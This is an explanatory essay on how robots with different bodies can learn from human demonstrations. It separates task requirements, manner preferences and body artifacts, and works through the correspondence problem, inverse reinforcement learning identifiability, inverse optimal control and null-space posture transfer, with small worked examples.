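# Which parts of human manner should carry over to a robot with a different body

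## Manner, outcome and the difference between bodies

A robot can learn a task from recordings of people doing it. Roboticists would like to use films of people cooking, tidying and repairing things because they are plentiful, while recordings of robots doing the same tasks are scarce and expensive. But the person on film has a different body from the robot. *Robot See, Robot Do* (Zakka and Zeng, 2022) gives an example from work at Google. A person moving pens between two containers carries the whole bunch across at once, but a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has to move them one at a time.

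Either way the pens end up in the cup, and that final state is the *outcome* of the task. *Manner* is how the agent got there: its posture, grip, force, pace, route and caution. Roboticists use *embodiment* to mean an agent's body in a broad sense, including its shape, joints, strength, senses and the way it touches things. Embodiments can differ greatly. A human hand has about 27 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), soft skin and a sense of touch all over. Robot hands have between 6 and 24, with rigid links and different proportions, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). A plain two-fingered gripper can only open and close.

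Nobody wants the gripper to imitate the scoop. But suppose the person in the film also lowers the pens into the cup instead of dropping them. The person might be taking care with the cup, which the robot should do too, or this might just be how a hand releases several pens at once, and the film would look the same either way.

### Four sources of manner

A person carrying a full cup of coffee across a desk keeps it level, steers it around an open laptop, and holds it by the handle with a bent elbow. These features have different causes, which matter more than the features themselves when a robot takes over the job.

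Keeping the cup level is a *task requirement*, because the task fails for any body that spills the coffee. The detour around the laptop is a *preference about manner*, a wish about how the task is done that would hold for any body. A straight line over the keyboard would deliver just as much coffee. The bent elbow and the fingers through the handle are *body artifacts*, there only because of the demonstrator's anatomy, strength or senses. The elbow bends because of the length of the human forearm, and the fingers go through the handle because the side of a hot mug hurts human skin. A gripper with rubber pads has neither problem. If the person records the demonstration by steering a robot arm by remote control, the cup may well creep across the desk with pauses that the person's own hand would never make. This creeping is a *recording artifact*, a feature that the recording or steering device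 produces.

Similar scenes recur in research on how robots learn what people want. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) imagine a robot bringing a mug down from a cabinet. Their example separates task requirements from preferences. A robot that tilts the cup so far that it will spill does the task incorrectly, while one that carries the coffee too high above the table ignores the user's personal preferences. But their user study also gives a reason for keeping the cup low, which is that a cup carried high may break if it slips. If that is why people want it low, the right height depends on how likely the carrier is to drop it, and so on the carrier's body. People would still want the cup unbroken if the carrier had a different body, but the right height might change.

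Slowness is harder to interpret because it can have several causes at once. A person may slow down because the coffee sloshes, a laptop is nearby, a heavy jug tires the arm, or the remote control lags.

Losey and colleagues also simulated how a robot can mistake an accidental movement for a preference. A person pushes the robot's arm to lower the cup and unintentionally pulls it towards their own body as well. A robot that learned from every aspect of the push wrongly learned to stay close to the person, who then had to correct it. The person made corrections on 5.24 timesteps on average, compared with 3.56 for a robot that updated only one aspect at a time. The researchers built the inward pull into the simulation, so the results illustrate the mistake but don't measure how often real people cause it.

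### The correspondence problem

It is not obvious what it would mean for a gripper to do "the same thing" as a hand, and imitation researchers faced this question well before anyone trained robots on internet video. Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, call it the correspondence problem and devoted a chapter to it, *The Correspondence Problem* (2002). They explain informally in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* that the imitator watches a behaviour that passes through a series of subgoals. It must then find actions for its own, possibly quite different, body that lead from a corresponding start through corresponding subgoals. Dolphins manage this with human trainers. They wiggle their pectoral fins when the trainer waves bent forearms, and lift their tails when the trainer lifts both legs out of the water.

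The formal version starts from two pairings. One pairs states of the demonstrator with states of the imitator, and the other pairs sequences of their actions. A single condition ties them together: from paired states, paired actions must lead to paired states. Pairing whole sequences is what lets one scoop by a hand correspond to a string of separate trips by a gripper. The imitator then cuts the demonstration into *k* pieces, with actions t₁ … tₖ and resulting states y₁ … yₖ, and looks for actions sᵢ and states xᵢ of its own that make the total mismatch as small as possible:

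Σ d((yᵢ, tᵢ), (xᵢ, sᵢ)), summed over the pieces.

Every decision about manner is a choice of *d*, the measure of mismatch, or of *k*. If *d* ignores states, only actions count, which students of animal behaviour call mimicry. If *d* ignores actions, only the states along the way count, which is emulation. With *k* = 1, only the end result counts. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn hold that a match is good or bad from the viewpoint of some observer, and they do not say which choice of *d* and *k* is right.

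The choice between matching manner and matching outcome matters even for a simple pose. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues, 2020) includes a drawing of an arm that puts its hand exactly where the demonstrator's hand is, with the rest of the arm folded quite differently. The imitation is perfect if only hand position counts, but a cruder arm with only two links does better when the position and direction of every link are compared.

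Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002), in *Imitation With ALICE*, studied this problem using chess pieces, whose "bodies" are their movement rules. When a queen moves three squares east, a rook can copy the move exactly and a king can do it in three steps. A bishop can't reach the target square, because it can only move between squares of one colour and the target is the other colour, so it goes northeast, then southeast, and finishes on a neighbouring square. A knight can reach the target, but only if at least one of its moves takes it farther away, and the simplest of their algorithms ruled out such moves. How closely the bishop's path resembled the queen's also depended on whether it had to match each of the queen's stops or just the last one.

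Applied to the cup, the levels of matching come out like this:

| What the robot matches | In the cup case | What remains of the person's manner |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The movements of shoulder, elbow and fingers | Nearly everything the robot's joints can reproduce, artifacts included |
| Subgoals | Cup lifted, cup beside the laptop, cup on the far side | The order of the steps and a rough route, but not posture, grip or the pace between points |
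| Final effect | A full cup on the far side of the desk | Only what the task cannot do without |

The middle row depends heavily on who picks the subgoals. Leave out "cup beside the laptop" and the detour is gone.

Alissandrakis and colleagues give an example of the bottom row. A robot that has watched a house painter can copy the brush strokes, or it can try to get the same even coverage by throwing a bucket of paint at the wall. They suggest judging the attempt by whether the paint covers every wall and misses the windows and carpet. Counting side effects as part of the outcome recovers some of the painter's care. It can't recover the detour around the laptop, because carrying the cup over the keyboard without spilling has the same outcome as carrying it around.

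Current work on retargeting (converting a recorded human movement into one that a given robot can perform) uses a similar ladder. *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) lists four levels, from lowest to highest: preserving the pose, contact with the right surfaces, changes in the object's state, and intent. At the level of intent, the robot may move in an entirely different way so long as it accomplishes the same task "under the same constraints". The paper argues that robotics should move toward this level. That seems right for pens, but a robot working at that level will respect a preference only if somebody has listed it as a constraint.

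No rung separates a person's wishes from artifacts of the human body, either. *Human Demonstrations as Post-Training Data for Any Robot Body* (Kallakuri, 2026) describes a system from the author's own company that discards the hand's motion and keeps the object's position and orientation over time, along with the intervals when the person held it. Each robot works out its own grasp, approach and retreat. In simulation, 31.2% of 157 pairings of a robot with a recording passed. Passing required, among other things, that the object stay within 50 mm and 15 degrees of the demonstrated path for at least 85% of the scored frames. For the coffee cup, such a record would preserve the detour but lose the grip force. It would also preserve any arc that came only from the human shoulder, and Kallakuri concedes that a robot that finds a better path is scored as having missed the demonstrated one. A robot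 could also pass and still spill the coffee, because a tilt of 15 degrees raises the liquid by about a centimetre at the rim of an ordinary mug, enough to spill a full one.

### Copied actions and learned rewards

A *policy* is the rule by which a robot chooses its next action from what it observes. The direct way to get one from a demonstration is to train the robot to do what the demonstrator did in each situation. Ebner von Eschenbach and colleagues note that copying works if the two bodies are alike and otherwise fails, because the copied actions have no counterpart. Price and Boutilier (2003), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, warn that a demonstrator with different abilities can mislead a learner. To prevent this, they had the learner test whether it could reproduce an observed step before relying on it.

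*Teleoperation* avoids this problem. A person steers the robot remotely, so the demonstration consists of movements the robot's own body made. Zakka and Zeng described it in 2022 as the predominant way to teach robots, and *Tokens of Motion* (2026) still lists it among the robot-collected experience that most manipulation policies learn from. It requires special hardware and someone who can operate it, and it is the source of recording artifacts.

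The alternative is to learn what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or piece of behaviour, and the robot learns by trial and error a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a common version, which assumes that the person picks better courses of action more often but not always, with a probability proportional to e raised to the total reward. The learner adjusts the reward function until the demonstrations become likely.

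A reward should transfer between bodies better than actions do because it can describe an outcome without specifying the movements that produce it. In an experiment by Hwang and colleagues, a robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The reward depends on the mug's orientation and its distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. For each of these five features, the user can want more, want less or not care, which gives 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where the user cares about none of them. None of these preferences refers to the robot's joints, so any robot that can hold a mug can score well using whatever joint movements it discovers. Similarly, a reward for getting the pens into the cup is the same whether the robot moves them in one scoop or several trips. Zakka and Zeng's method, XIRL, uses this idea to learn a reward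 from videos of differently shaped agents.

Inverse reinforcement learning relies on the assumption that a reward learned from one body will work for another, as Ebner von Eschenbach and colleagues say. This holds only as far as the terms in the reward describe the world both bodies share. A reward that scored wrist angle would transfer no better than a copied wrist movement. Many different rewards also fit the same demonstration, and some include features specific to the demonstrator's anatomy.

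### Two opposite errors

One error is to copy human anatomy. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when the goal stays the same, such as "lift the cup", changing the number of fingers can change the grasp and contacts needed to succeed. According to the survey *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026), some human motions have no feasible robot version, and others map to the same robot command. A robot that copies human motion anyway becomes clumsy or unsafe. *Dexterous Robot Manipulation from Human Demonstrations via Contact-Anchored Retargeting* (2026) compares several ways of transferring 100 recorded hand movements to a robot hand. The one that brought the fingers closest to their targets, within 10.6 mm on average, also had a joint-limit violation rate of 29.9% and made the joints jitter. In the experiments of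 *ART* (2026), a two-jaw gripper that copied its contact points directly from human behaviour succeeded in 58.3% of its trials. Human data was still useful there, since the full method, which adapts the human contact pattern to the gripper, predicted good contact points better than a version without human data, however much robot data the two had.

The other error is to discard manner. In the user study by Losey and colleagues, the robot arm began each task with the right destination and an objective that rewarded little besides a short path. Depending on the task, it let a cup tilt, carried it too high or carried it over a laptop, and ten participants pushed the arm to correct it. One version of the robot yielded to each push and then returned to its plan, while the other revised its objective. On a seven-point scale of how well the robot understood what they wanted, participants gave the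 first version 1.70 and the second 5.10. The researchers had chosen the desired manner and shown it to the participants beforehand, so the study does not show what people would have asked for unprompted. But a robot given only the destination did need correcting on every task.

Discarding human manner is often harder to notice than copying human anatomy, because the robot still completes the task. Copied anatomy tends to show up as dropped objects and strained joints. Domae and colleagues observe that researchers evaluate many robot foundation models (large models meant to serve many tasks and robots) mainly by whether the robot eventually succeeds. By that measure, a robot succeeds even if it carries a full cup over a laptop, as long as it delivers the cup without spilling.

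## Why watching alone cannot separate preference from anatomy

A robot that should copy a person's detour around a laptop but not their bent elbow has to tell which comes from preference and which from anatomy. A video of one person doing the task once does not contain enough information to do this, however clear the picture is.

### Three costs and one sum

Suppose that a person considers the possible ways *x* of doing a task and picks the one with the lowest total cost:

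x* = the x that minimises T(x) + P(x) + B_person(x)

T(x) measures how badly a movement x does the task, and is enormous for any movement that spills the coffee. P(x) measures how much the person minds the task being done this way, whoever does it. B_person(x) measures the effort and discomfort the movement causes this particular body. The robot should keep the first two terms and replace the third with its own, minimising T(x) + P(x) + B_robot(x).

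An observer sees only x*, which shows only that P + B_person is lowest there. If we add any function g(x) to P and subtract it from B_person, the sum doesn't change, so the person behaves exactly as before. The robot may behave differently, because it discards B_person and keeps P, which now includes g.

Suppose the person can carry the cup by a low route around the laptop or a high route over it. The low route takes 2 units of effort. The high route takes 5, plus an unknown penalty *p* for passing over the laptop. Both routes deliver the coffee, so the task cost is the same and drops out. If the person goes low, 2 is less than 5 + *p*, so *p* is greater than −3. The person may mind passing over the laptop a great deal (*p* = 10), not mind at all (*p* = 0), or even rather like it (*p* = −2).

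Suppose a robot with a different body takes over, and the low route takes it 4 units of effort and the high route 3. It should go low only if p is greater than 1. The films show only that p is greater than −3, so they don't settle which route it should take, and more films of the same desk wouldn't either.

Then somebody rearranges the desk so that the low route takes the person 6 units of effort and the high route takes 3. If the person still goes low, p must be greater than 3, so the robot should go low too, even though the exact value of p is still unknown.

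| Who chooses | Effort, low route | Effort, high route | Goes low only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, original desk | 2 | 5 | p > −3 |
| Person, rearranged desk | 6 | 3 | p > 3 |
| Robot | 4 | 3 | p > 1 |

The rearranged desk would not have settled the question if the person had switched to the high route, because p could then be anywhere between −3 and 3. The ideal test is a desk where the low route is exactly 1 unit harder for the person than the high one, as it is for the robot. The robot could then work out which route to take from either choice. So the robot learns most from situations where the person's body faces the same trade-off as its own.

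Real people don't always take the route with the lower total penalty, but this variation doesn't let an observer separate effort from preference. Under the exponential rule that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes, the person takes the original low route with probability 1/(1 + e^−(3+p)). An observer who watches long enough can estimate 3 + p precisely instead of only bounding it. If the person goes low 95% of the time, the sum is about 3. That 3 might be all effort, or the two routes might be equally tiring and the person might mind the laptop by 3.

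The example also takes the effort figures as known. Inferring them from the same choices that are supposed to reveal p would be circular.

### Breaking the tie

One way to separate preference from anatomy is to vary the situation, as with the rearranged desk. Another is to watch people with different bodies. If a child, a tall adult and someone with an arm in a sling all go around the laptop, their anatomy is a less likely explanation, which is one reason to pool demonstrations from different bodies when learning a reward. But people share much of their anatomy, so no number of human demonstrators will reveal which habits come from having an elbow.

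A third way is to measure how demanding a movement is for the body without using the person's choice as evidence. *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (Rebula, Schaal and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which healthy people used more energy when they walked with an altered step width, step length or arm swing than in their usual gait. Energy use thus explains much of how people walk, so there is less reason to suppose that they also want walking to look that way. Subtracting a separate estimate of comfort from a recorded posture follows the same logic.

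Finally, researchers can ask people what they prefer, either directly or by having them compare videos. People can answer about the robot's arm rather than their own, so nobody has to infer their preferences from how they move. This works only for the features that somebody thought to ask about.

Infants may already make use of varied situations. In *Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants* (2002), György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a light box by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this while her hands were occupied holding a blanket around her shoulders, and others saw her do it with her hands free on the table. When the infants got the box themselves, 69% of those who had seen her hands free used their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied.

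The three-cost model suggests an explanation. When the adult's hands are full, using the head is the easiest option, so an observer can't tell from it whether the head is a good choice in itself. When the adult's hands are free, using the head is awkward, so the adult must have had some reason for it. On this reading, the infants discounted manner that circumstances had forced on the adult.

A rival explanation concerns the infants' own bodies. A 14-month-old who leans forward to touch a box with its head needs its hands on the table for support. The adult's hands were also on the table in the free-hands condition, so infants in that condition, unlike those who saw the blanket, saw a movement they could match to one of their own. Markus Paulus and colleagues tested this explanation in *Imitation in Infancy: Rational or Motor Resonance?* (2011). They studied 95 infants in five conditions,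 varying how efficient the action looked and how well infants could match it, and concluded that matching mattered more. Both explanations predict the gap between 69% and 21%, so the gap is not evidence for one over the other. I would not treat the experiment as proof that infants reason about constraints, though adults plainly can.

### What the theory guarantees

Inverse reinforcement learning describes a task as a set of states, a set of actions and the *dynamics*, a rule for which state follows when an agent takes an action. The body affects this description largely through the dynamics, because the same turn of the shoulder moves a cup farther on a long arm than on a short one. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

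Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a reward learned from one body can fail on another. Take the true reward r for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and change it to

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function of the state. The agent gets a bonus on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. The bonuses cancel over time, apart from a fixed amount for the starting state, so the best behaviour stays the same. A learner that watches one expert therefore cannot tell r from r̂.

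These bonuses cause trouble when the learned reward includes them in its scores for actions. Suppose turning the shoulder left moves the cup toward the far side of the desk, and the learned reward includes a bonus for turning left. On an arm mounted the other way round, the same turn moves the cup away from the far side but still earns the bonus. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics.

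Their remedy is to let the learned reward depend only on the state. They prove that this works under any dynamics if the true reward also depends only on the state and the training dynamics connect the states in a suitable way. To test it, they learned a reward from the running of a simulated four-legged "ant", then shrank and disabled its two front legs and retrained it on that reward. The intact ant had run sideways, but the injured ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. It scored 130.3, while a policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8. The learned reward carried over the goal without the old gait, as it should, but the injured ant still scored less than half of the 315.5 it reached when trained on the true reward.

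A state-only reward can also lose things worth keeping. On a simulated half-cheetah whose body did not change, Fu and colleagues' method scored 891.9 with the state-only restriction and 1839.8 without it. In the coffee cup example, height, tilt and distance from the laptop are all states, but the reward cannot capture a wish for a gentle grip unless the state also includes force. The restriction also leaves some effects of the person's body in the reward. Holding a cup high tires the shoulder for as long as the cup stays up, so a penalty on height fits the person's behaviour whether they prefer the cup low or are sparing a sore shoulder.

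How much does one expert leave undetermined? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an exact answer for an idealised expert who follows the same exponential rule. The observer knows the probability π(a|s) of every action in every state, along with the dynamics, the discount factor and λ, the degree of randomness. Even then, for any function v of the state, the reward

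r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the expected v of the next state)

explains the behaviour perfectly. A grid with 100 squares and four moves has 400 unknown rewards. The probabilities of the four moves add up to one in each square, so they supply only 300 independent numbers, and 100 remain free.

Observing a second expert can supply the missing information. Cao and colleagues prove that if two experts have the same reward but their dynamics or discount factors differ in the right way, at most one reward fits both, up to an added constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They stack the two experts' dynamics into a single matrix and check whether its rank, the number of independent columns, is 2n − 1 for n states. Two 100-square grids passed this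 test, although they differed only in how often a random step replaced the chosen one (a setting of 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other).

However, a robot does not need to know the whole reward, as long as every reward that fits the people it watched recommends the right behaviour for its own body. In the route example, knowing that p > 3 was enough. Rolland and colleagues prove that this holds for a third set of dynamics when watching an expert there would narrow down the reward no further. In one experiment, they added a wind that pushed the agent around and that the agent could not influence. No number of experts can identify the full reward in such a world. Yet after four experts in different winds, a fifth narrowed down the reward no further, and the recovered reward produced the best behaviour in a wind that none of them had faced.

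Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features also helps to identify it. In an economic model of a firm's investment, Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward from two experts until they told the learner which three features the reward depended on. For a robot, the features might be tilt, height and distance from the laptop. If the person cares about something not on that list, identification is no longer guaranteed.

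Filming two different bodies is not enough to recover the preference. The theorems assume that both experts have the same reward, but in the three-cost model the experts share T and P but not B, so someone has to subtract each body's cost first. Otherwise, if an adult and a child both avoid the high route because lifting is tiring, their avoidance could be mistaken for a shared preference. The theorems also assume the same states and actions, but a hand and a gripper have different actions, so the correspondence problem returns. Finally, they assume exact knowledge of behaviour and dynamics, when in practice both are estimates.

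Finding a single answer does not show that these assumptions hold. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a toy problem with two experts whose discount factors the learner had to guess. For every pair of guesses, exactly one reward reproduced the experts' behaviour, and it was not necessarily the true one. About 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks. A wrong guess about a demonstrator's body could plausibly also lead to a reward that fits the demonstrations but does badly on new tasks.

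If a teacher can arrange the situations, some are more informative than others. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates ambiguity that more observation can remove from ambiguity that it can't. For example, no observation can distinguish rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because they differ only in units and lead to the same behaviour under any dynamics. A learner free to choose the dynamics can remove the rest of the ambiguity with a small number of experiments that grows only logarithmically.

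Real teachers have fewer options, and each demonstration takes time. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first cycle through the available dynamics to roughly estimate the reward, then request demonstrations where they would reduce the remaining uncertainty. This method substantially cut the number of demonstrations needed to learn a reward that transfers. At the desk, the method would mean moving the laptop to wherever the person's choice is hardest to predict.

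### Estimating what the body contributes

Researchers who study human movement have spent years trying to work out the body's term. Their method, *inverse optimal control*, is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning but is usually described in terms of costs instead of rewards. They list candidate costs, such as energy or jerkiness, and search for the weights that give the recorded movement the lowest total cost of any available movement.

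Bastien Berret and colleagues applied it to reaching in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (2011). Seated people pointed at a vertical bar from five starting postures and could choose the height at which they touched it. No single cost matched their average movements as well as a mixture of the mechanical work done at the joints and the smoothness of the joints' motion.

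In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same recordings, letting the weights change during each reach, and got a different result. Joint acceleration dominated, changes in joint torque came second, and energy mattered little. They point out that joint angles predicted from the 2011 weights differ from the recorded ones by 15.4 degrees on average. With errors that large, many mixtures of weights fit about equally badly, and the data may be unable to show whether energy matters.

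The new analysis also found one set of changing weights for all 15 people and all five postures. Mehrdad and colleagues report that these weights cut the error by 27%, but the errors they list for the separate postures average 12.5 degrees, down from 15.7, which is a cut of about 20%. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, used only two people. Weights learned from one predicted the other's reaches to within about 8 degrees.

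A cost that people share does not necessarily come from their bodies. In the 2026 analysis, the penalty on acceleration rises towards the end of the reach, which the researchers attribute to the need to stop precisely at the target. That need comes from the task, but it appears in the results as a cost of moving the joints. All seven candidate costs describe the motion or effort of the arm, and their weights can change every few samples. If the participants had also had a preference about manner, the method could only have represented it through the weights on those seven costs.

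Simulations show how often such mistakes happen, because the experimenter knows the true costs. Rebula and colleagues generated walking with a simple five-part model and then tried to recover the costs behind it. Under ideal conditions, the recovered weights were off by less than 1% on average. They then added three irrelevant candidates: torso angle, step length and foot height. When the true costs had equal weights, the method gave substantial weight to the irrelevant ones but still reproduced the walk closely, so checking only whether the predicted movement looked right would have missed the error.

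Rebula and colleagues also warn that if the model leaves out something the task requires, the method may report it as a preference. Limits of the body cause the same confusion. Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2019), in *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, simulated a pendulum driven by a motor with a maximum torque. A learner that was not given this limit inferred the wrong objective from stretches of movement where the motor reached it, and nearly the right one from later stretches. Their method estimates the limits and the objective together. When they applied it to three people moving one end of a jointed object, including limits on shoulder movement improved the predictions. Without such limits, a method may mistake a shoulder's inability to move farther for a dislike of reaching there.

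Noise makes the problem worse. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, review evidence that with one popular fast method, a very small amount of noise can produce completely different weights. Their alternative tolerated large amounts of noise in simulated reaching and ran 15 times faster than the slow but sturdier classical approach. Better algorithms do not remove the ambiguity, though, because several weightings can make the same movement optimal, as Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022) show in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*. They propose measuring how far a recorded movement lies from anything the candidate cost functions could produce. A large distance means the candidates are inadequate, but a small one does not identify the right weighting.

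Costs recovered from people can still be useful to a robot. In *From Human to Humanoid Locomotion* (2010), Katja Mombaur and colleagues recorded people walking to target positions and orientations, recovered a cost for the paths they took, and used it to generate natural-looking paths for the humanoid robot HRP-2. The cost described the path of the whole body across the floor, which a person and a humanoid both have. Rebula and colleagues note that a cost based on human muscles would be of limited use to a robot, and suggest that more abstract costs would be more portable.

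Even an abstract cost function can reflect human anatomy. If people approach a doorway in a curve partly because human legs are bad at stepping sideways, a humanoid that uses the cost function recovered from watching them will curve too, even if its own legs sidestep well.

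## Posture and joint movement

A person opens a drawer by bringing a hand to the handle and pulling. The elbow can point at the floor, stick out sideways or be anywhere in between, and the drawer still opens. Roboticists call this *redundancy*, meaning that the arm has more ways to move than the task requires. Six numbers fix the position and orientation of a hand, so an arm with seven joints has one degree of freedom to spare and can swing its elbow while the hand stays still.

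Manavalan, Ray and Howard (2020), in *Exploiting Ergonomic Priors in Human-to-Robot Task Transfer*, point out that people opening drawers usually keep the wrist straight, because bending it is uncomfortable, and the elbow low, because holding it up means working against gravity. Both habits are artifacts of the human body. A robot whose gears hold its joints in place may use almost no energy to keep its elbow raised, and would waste energy by lowering it.

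Copying the straight wrist can be dangerous. On some robot arms, a straight wrist is a *singular posture*, in which the arm cannot move its hand in some direction. Near such a posture, a small hand movement can require very high joint speeds. Tan, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Redundancy Resolution for Real-Time Bimanual Humanoid Teleoperation*, moved a hand target past the edge of a humanoid arm's reach, and a standard controller commanded a joint speed of 124 radians per second, or about 20 turns per second.

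### Splitting a movement into task and comfort

Manavalan and colleagues want the robot to keep the part of the movement that the task needs and replace the rest. They describe the person's movement with a formula that engineers already use to control robot arms:

u = A†b + Nπ, where N = I − A†A

Here u is the list of joint speeds. The matrix A picks out the combinations of joint movement that matter to the task, and b gives the speed the task requires of them. A†, the pseudo-inverse of A, turns b into the smallest joint movement that meets this requirement. The comfort policy π is how the joints would move if there were no task. N removes from π everything that would disturb the task, leaving only movement in the task's *null space*, the set of joint movements that don't affect the task.

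Suppose an arm has two joints and only the first one moves the drawer, so A = [1 0]. The drawer should move at 0.3, so b = 0.3. If comfort were the only concern, the joints would turn at −0.2 and 0.5, so π = (−0.2, 0.5). Multiplying π by N removes the −0.2, which would interfere with the drawer, and keeps the 0.5. The person therefore moves with u = (0.3, 0.5).

Now a robot with the same two joints opens the drawer, and its own best posture requires ψ = (0.1, −0.4) instead of π. N removes the 0.1 and keeps the −0.4, so the robot moves with u = (0.3, −0.4). The drawer opens at the same speed, but the second joint turns the other way.

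In practice the robot observes only u and the posture at each moment, and has to work out A, b and N. Manavalan and colleagues make this possible by basing π on Rapid Upper Limb Assessment (RULA), a procedure for scoring the strain of working postures, instead of having the robot infer it. They assume that every joint drifts towards the middle of its best-scoring range. For an arm seen from the side, that means a hanging upper arm, an elbow bent at a right angle and a straight wrist.

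Once the learner has π, it can find N because the task part and the comfort part of a movement are always at right angles. It searches for the N that brings πᵀN(u − π) closest to zero across all the observations. In the example, u − π = (0.5, 0). The correct N keeps only the second number of π, so the result is 0.5 × 0 = 0. If the learner wrongly guessed that the second joint moved the drawer, N would keep only the first number, and the nonzero result, −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1, would show the mistake.

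One observation is not enough, because an N that happens to cancel π entirely also gives zero. An all-zero N passes with any number of observations, so the learner also has to know how many dimensions the task takes up.

The learner then subtracts Nπ from the recorded movement, which leaves the task part, and adds Nψ, where ψ might steer the robot away from its own joint limits or singular postures. If the robot has a different number of joints from the person, the person's A does not fit it. Manavalan and colleagues therefore express A in terms of the hand's position and orientation, then calculate which of the robot's joint movements have the same effect on its hand.

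The method is almost exact in simulation, where the right answer is known. For a simple two-dimensional system, it recovered the comfort part from five observations with a normalised error below 10⁻¹⁴. On a simulated arm with three links, it reproduced a new reach accurately after learning from one two-second recording. The leading earlier method, which has to infer the comfort part by comparing varied tasks, ended up at a different target. Manavalan and colleagues also put the simulated arm next to an obstacle. Copying the whole demonstration would have driven two of the arm's links into it, but with a different ψ the arm reached the same point without touching the obstacle. An arm with seven links of different lengths could also reproduce the reach.

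This accuracy depends on knowing the comfort policy π. When the researchers added modest random noise to the assumed policy, the average error reached 0.1 at some noise levels. A wrong theory of what people find comfortable could cause larger errors than random noise, because those errors would all be in the same direction and more data would not average them out.

In the real test, one person opened and closed a set of three drawers 45 times in front of a phone camera, and software estimated the angles of the shoulder, elbow and wrist. The method consistently identified the hand's height and forward position as fixed by the task, and its orientation as free. A Sawyer robot arm with seven joints then reproduced one drawer-closing movement using its own posture. This shows that the transfer can work, but Manavalan and colleagues report no success rate over repeated trials. Because the camera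 filmed from the side and the model of the arm was two-dimensional, the method also would not have registered an elbow sticking out sideways, which is the paper's opening example of redundancy.

### When the spare joint carries a preference

The formula counts any movement the task does not need as comfort. Suppose the person opening a drawer keeps an elbow in to avoid jostling someone sitting beside it. This is a preference about manner, since the neighbour would not want to be jostled by a robot either. But if the tucked elbow is also the comfortable position, the recording is the same as before, with u = (0.3, 0.5) and the second joint drawing the elbow in. The method attributes the 0.5 to comfort and replaces it with −0.4, so the robot opens the drawer but swings its elbow into the neighbour.

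A preference can be detected in the recording if it makes the person's movement less comfortable. If the person lifts the elbow to clear a child's head, the movement might be u = (0.3, −0.2). The correct N then gives 0.5 × (−0.2 − 0.5) = −0.35 instead of zero, so the recording no longer fits the assumed comfort policy. Manavalan and colleagues allow for a similar case, in which a low elbow would hit an obstacle, so the task extends to the elbow and overrides the habit. A learner could in principle learn to treat the elbow as part of the task, but the one in the drawer experiment could not, because the only candidates for the task were the position and orientation of the hand.

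Some researchers think preferences should be handled in the null space. *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) uses the term broadly, for all the plans that meet a robot's requirements for safety and competence. One example is a robot that feeds people who need help eating. Many arm postures hold the fork above the plate, but some block the user's view, and users differ in how much they mind. The robot sometimes asks whether its arm is in the way and learns a limit for that user. In a demonstration, a real robot moved the plate to keep the view clear and later applied the same limit to a drink it had not served before.

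*PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that washes people in bed and may rest its arm on someone's torso while reaching across to wipe an upper arm. Its controller ranks objectives, which include following the planned path with the hand and staying within a comfort limit for each part of the body. It pursues each objective only through movements that don't interfere with those ranked above it (their null space). The robot changes the ranking in response to remarks such as "my stomach hurts a bit", so the division between the task and everything else isn't fixed, and a person's comfort can outrank the accuracy of the hand.

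Both robots learn these preferences from what users tell them, not from a demonstrator's posture. For the drawer, the same approach would mean choosing ψ to suit the neighbour as well as the robot's joints. But one value of ψ may not suit both. A seven-joint arm that has to hold its hand in an exact position and orientation has only one spare degree of freedom, and the elbow position that suits the neighbour might be close to a joint limit.

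### Current retargeting

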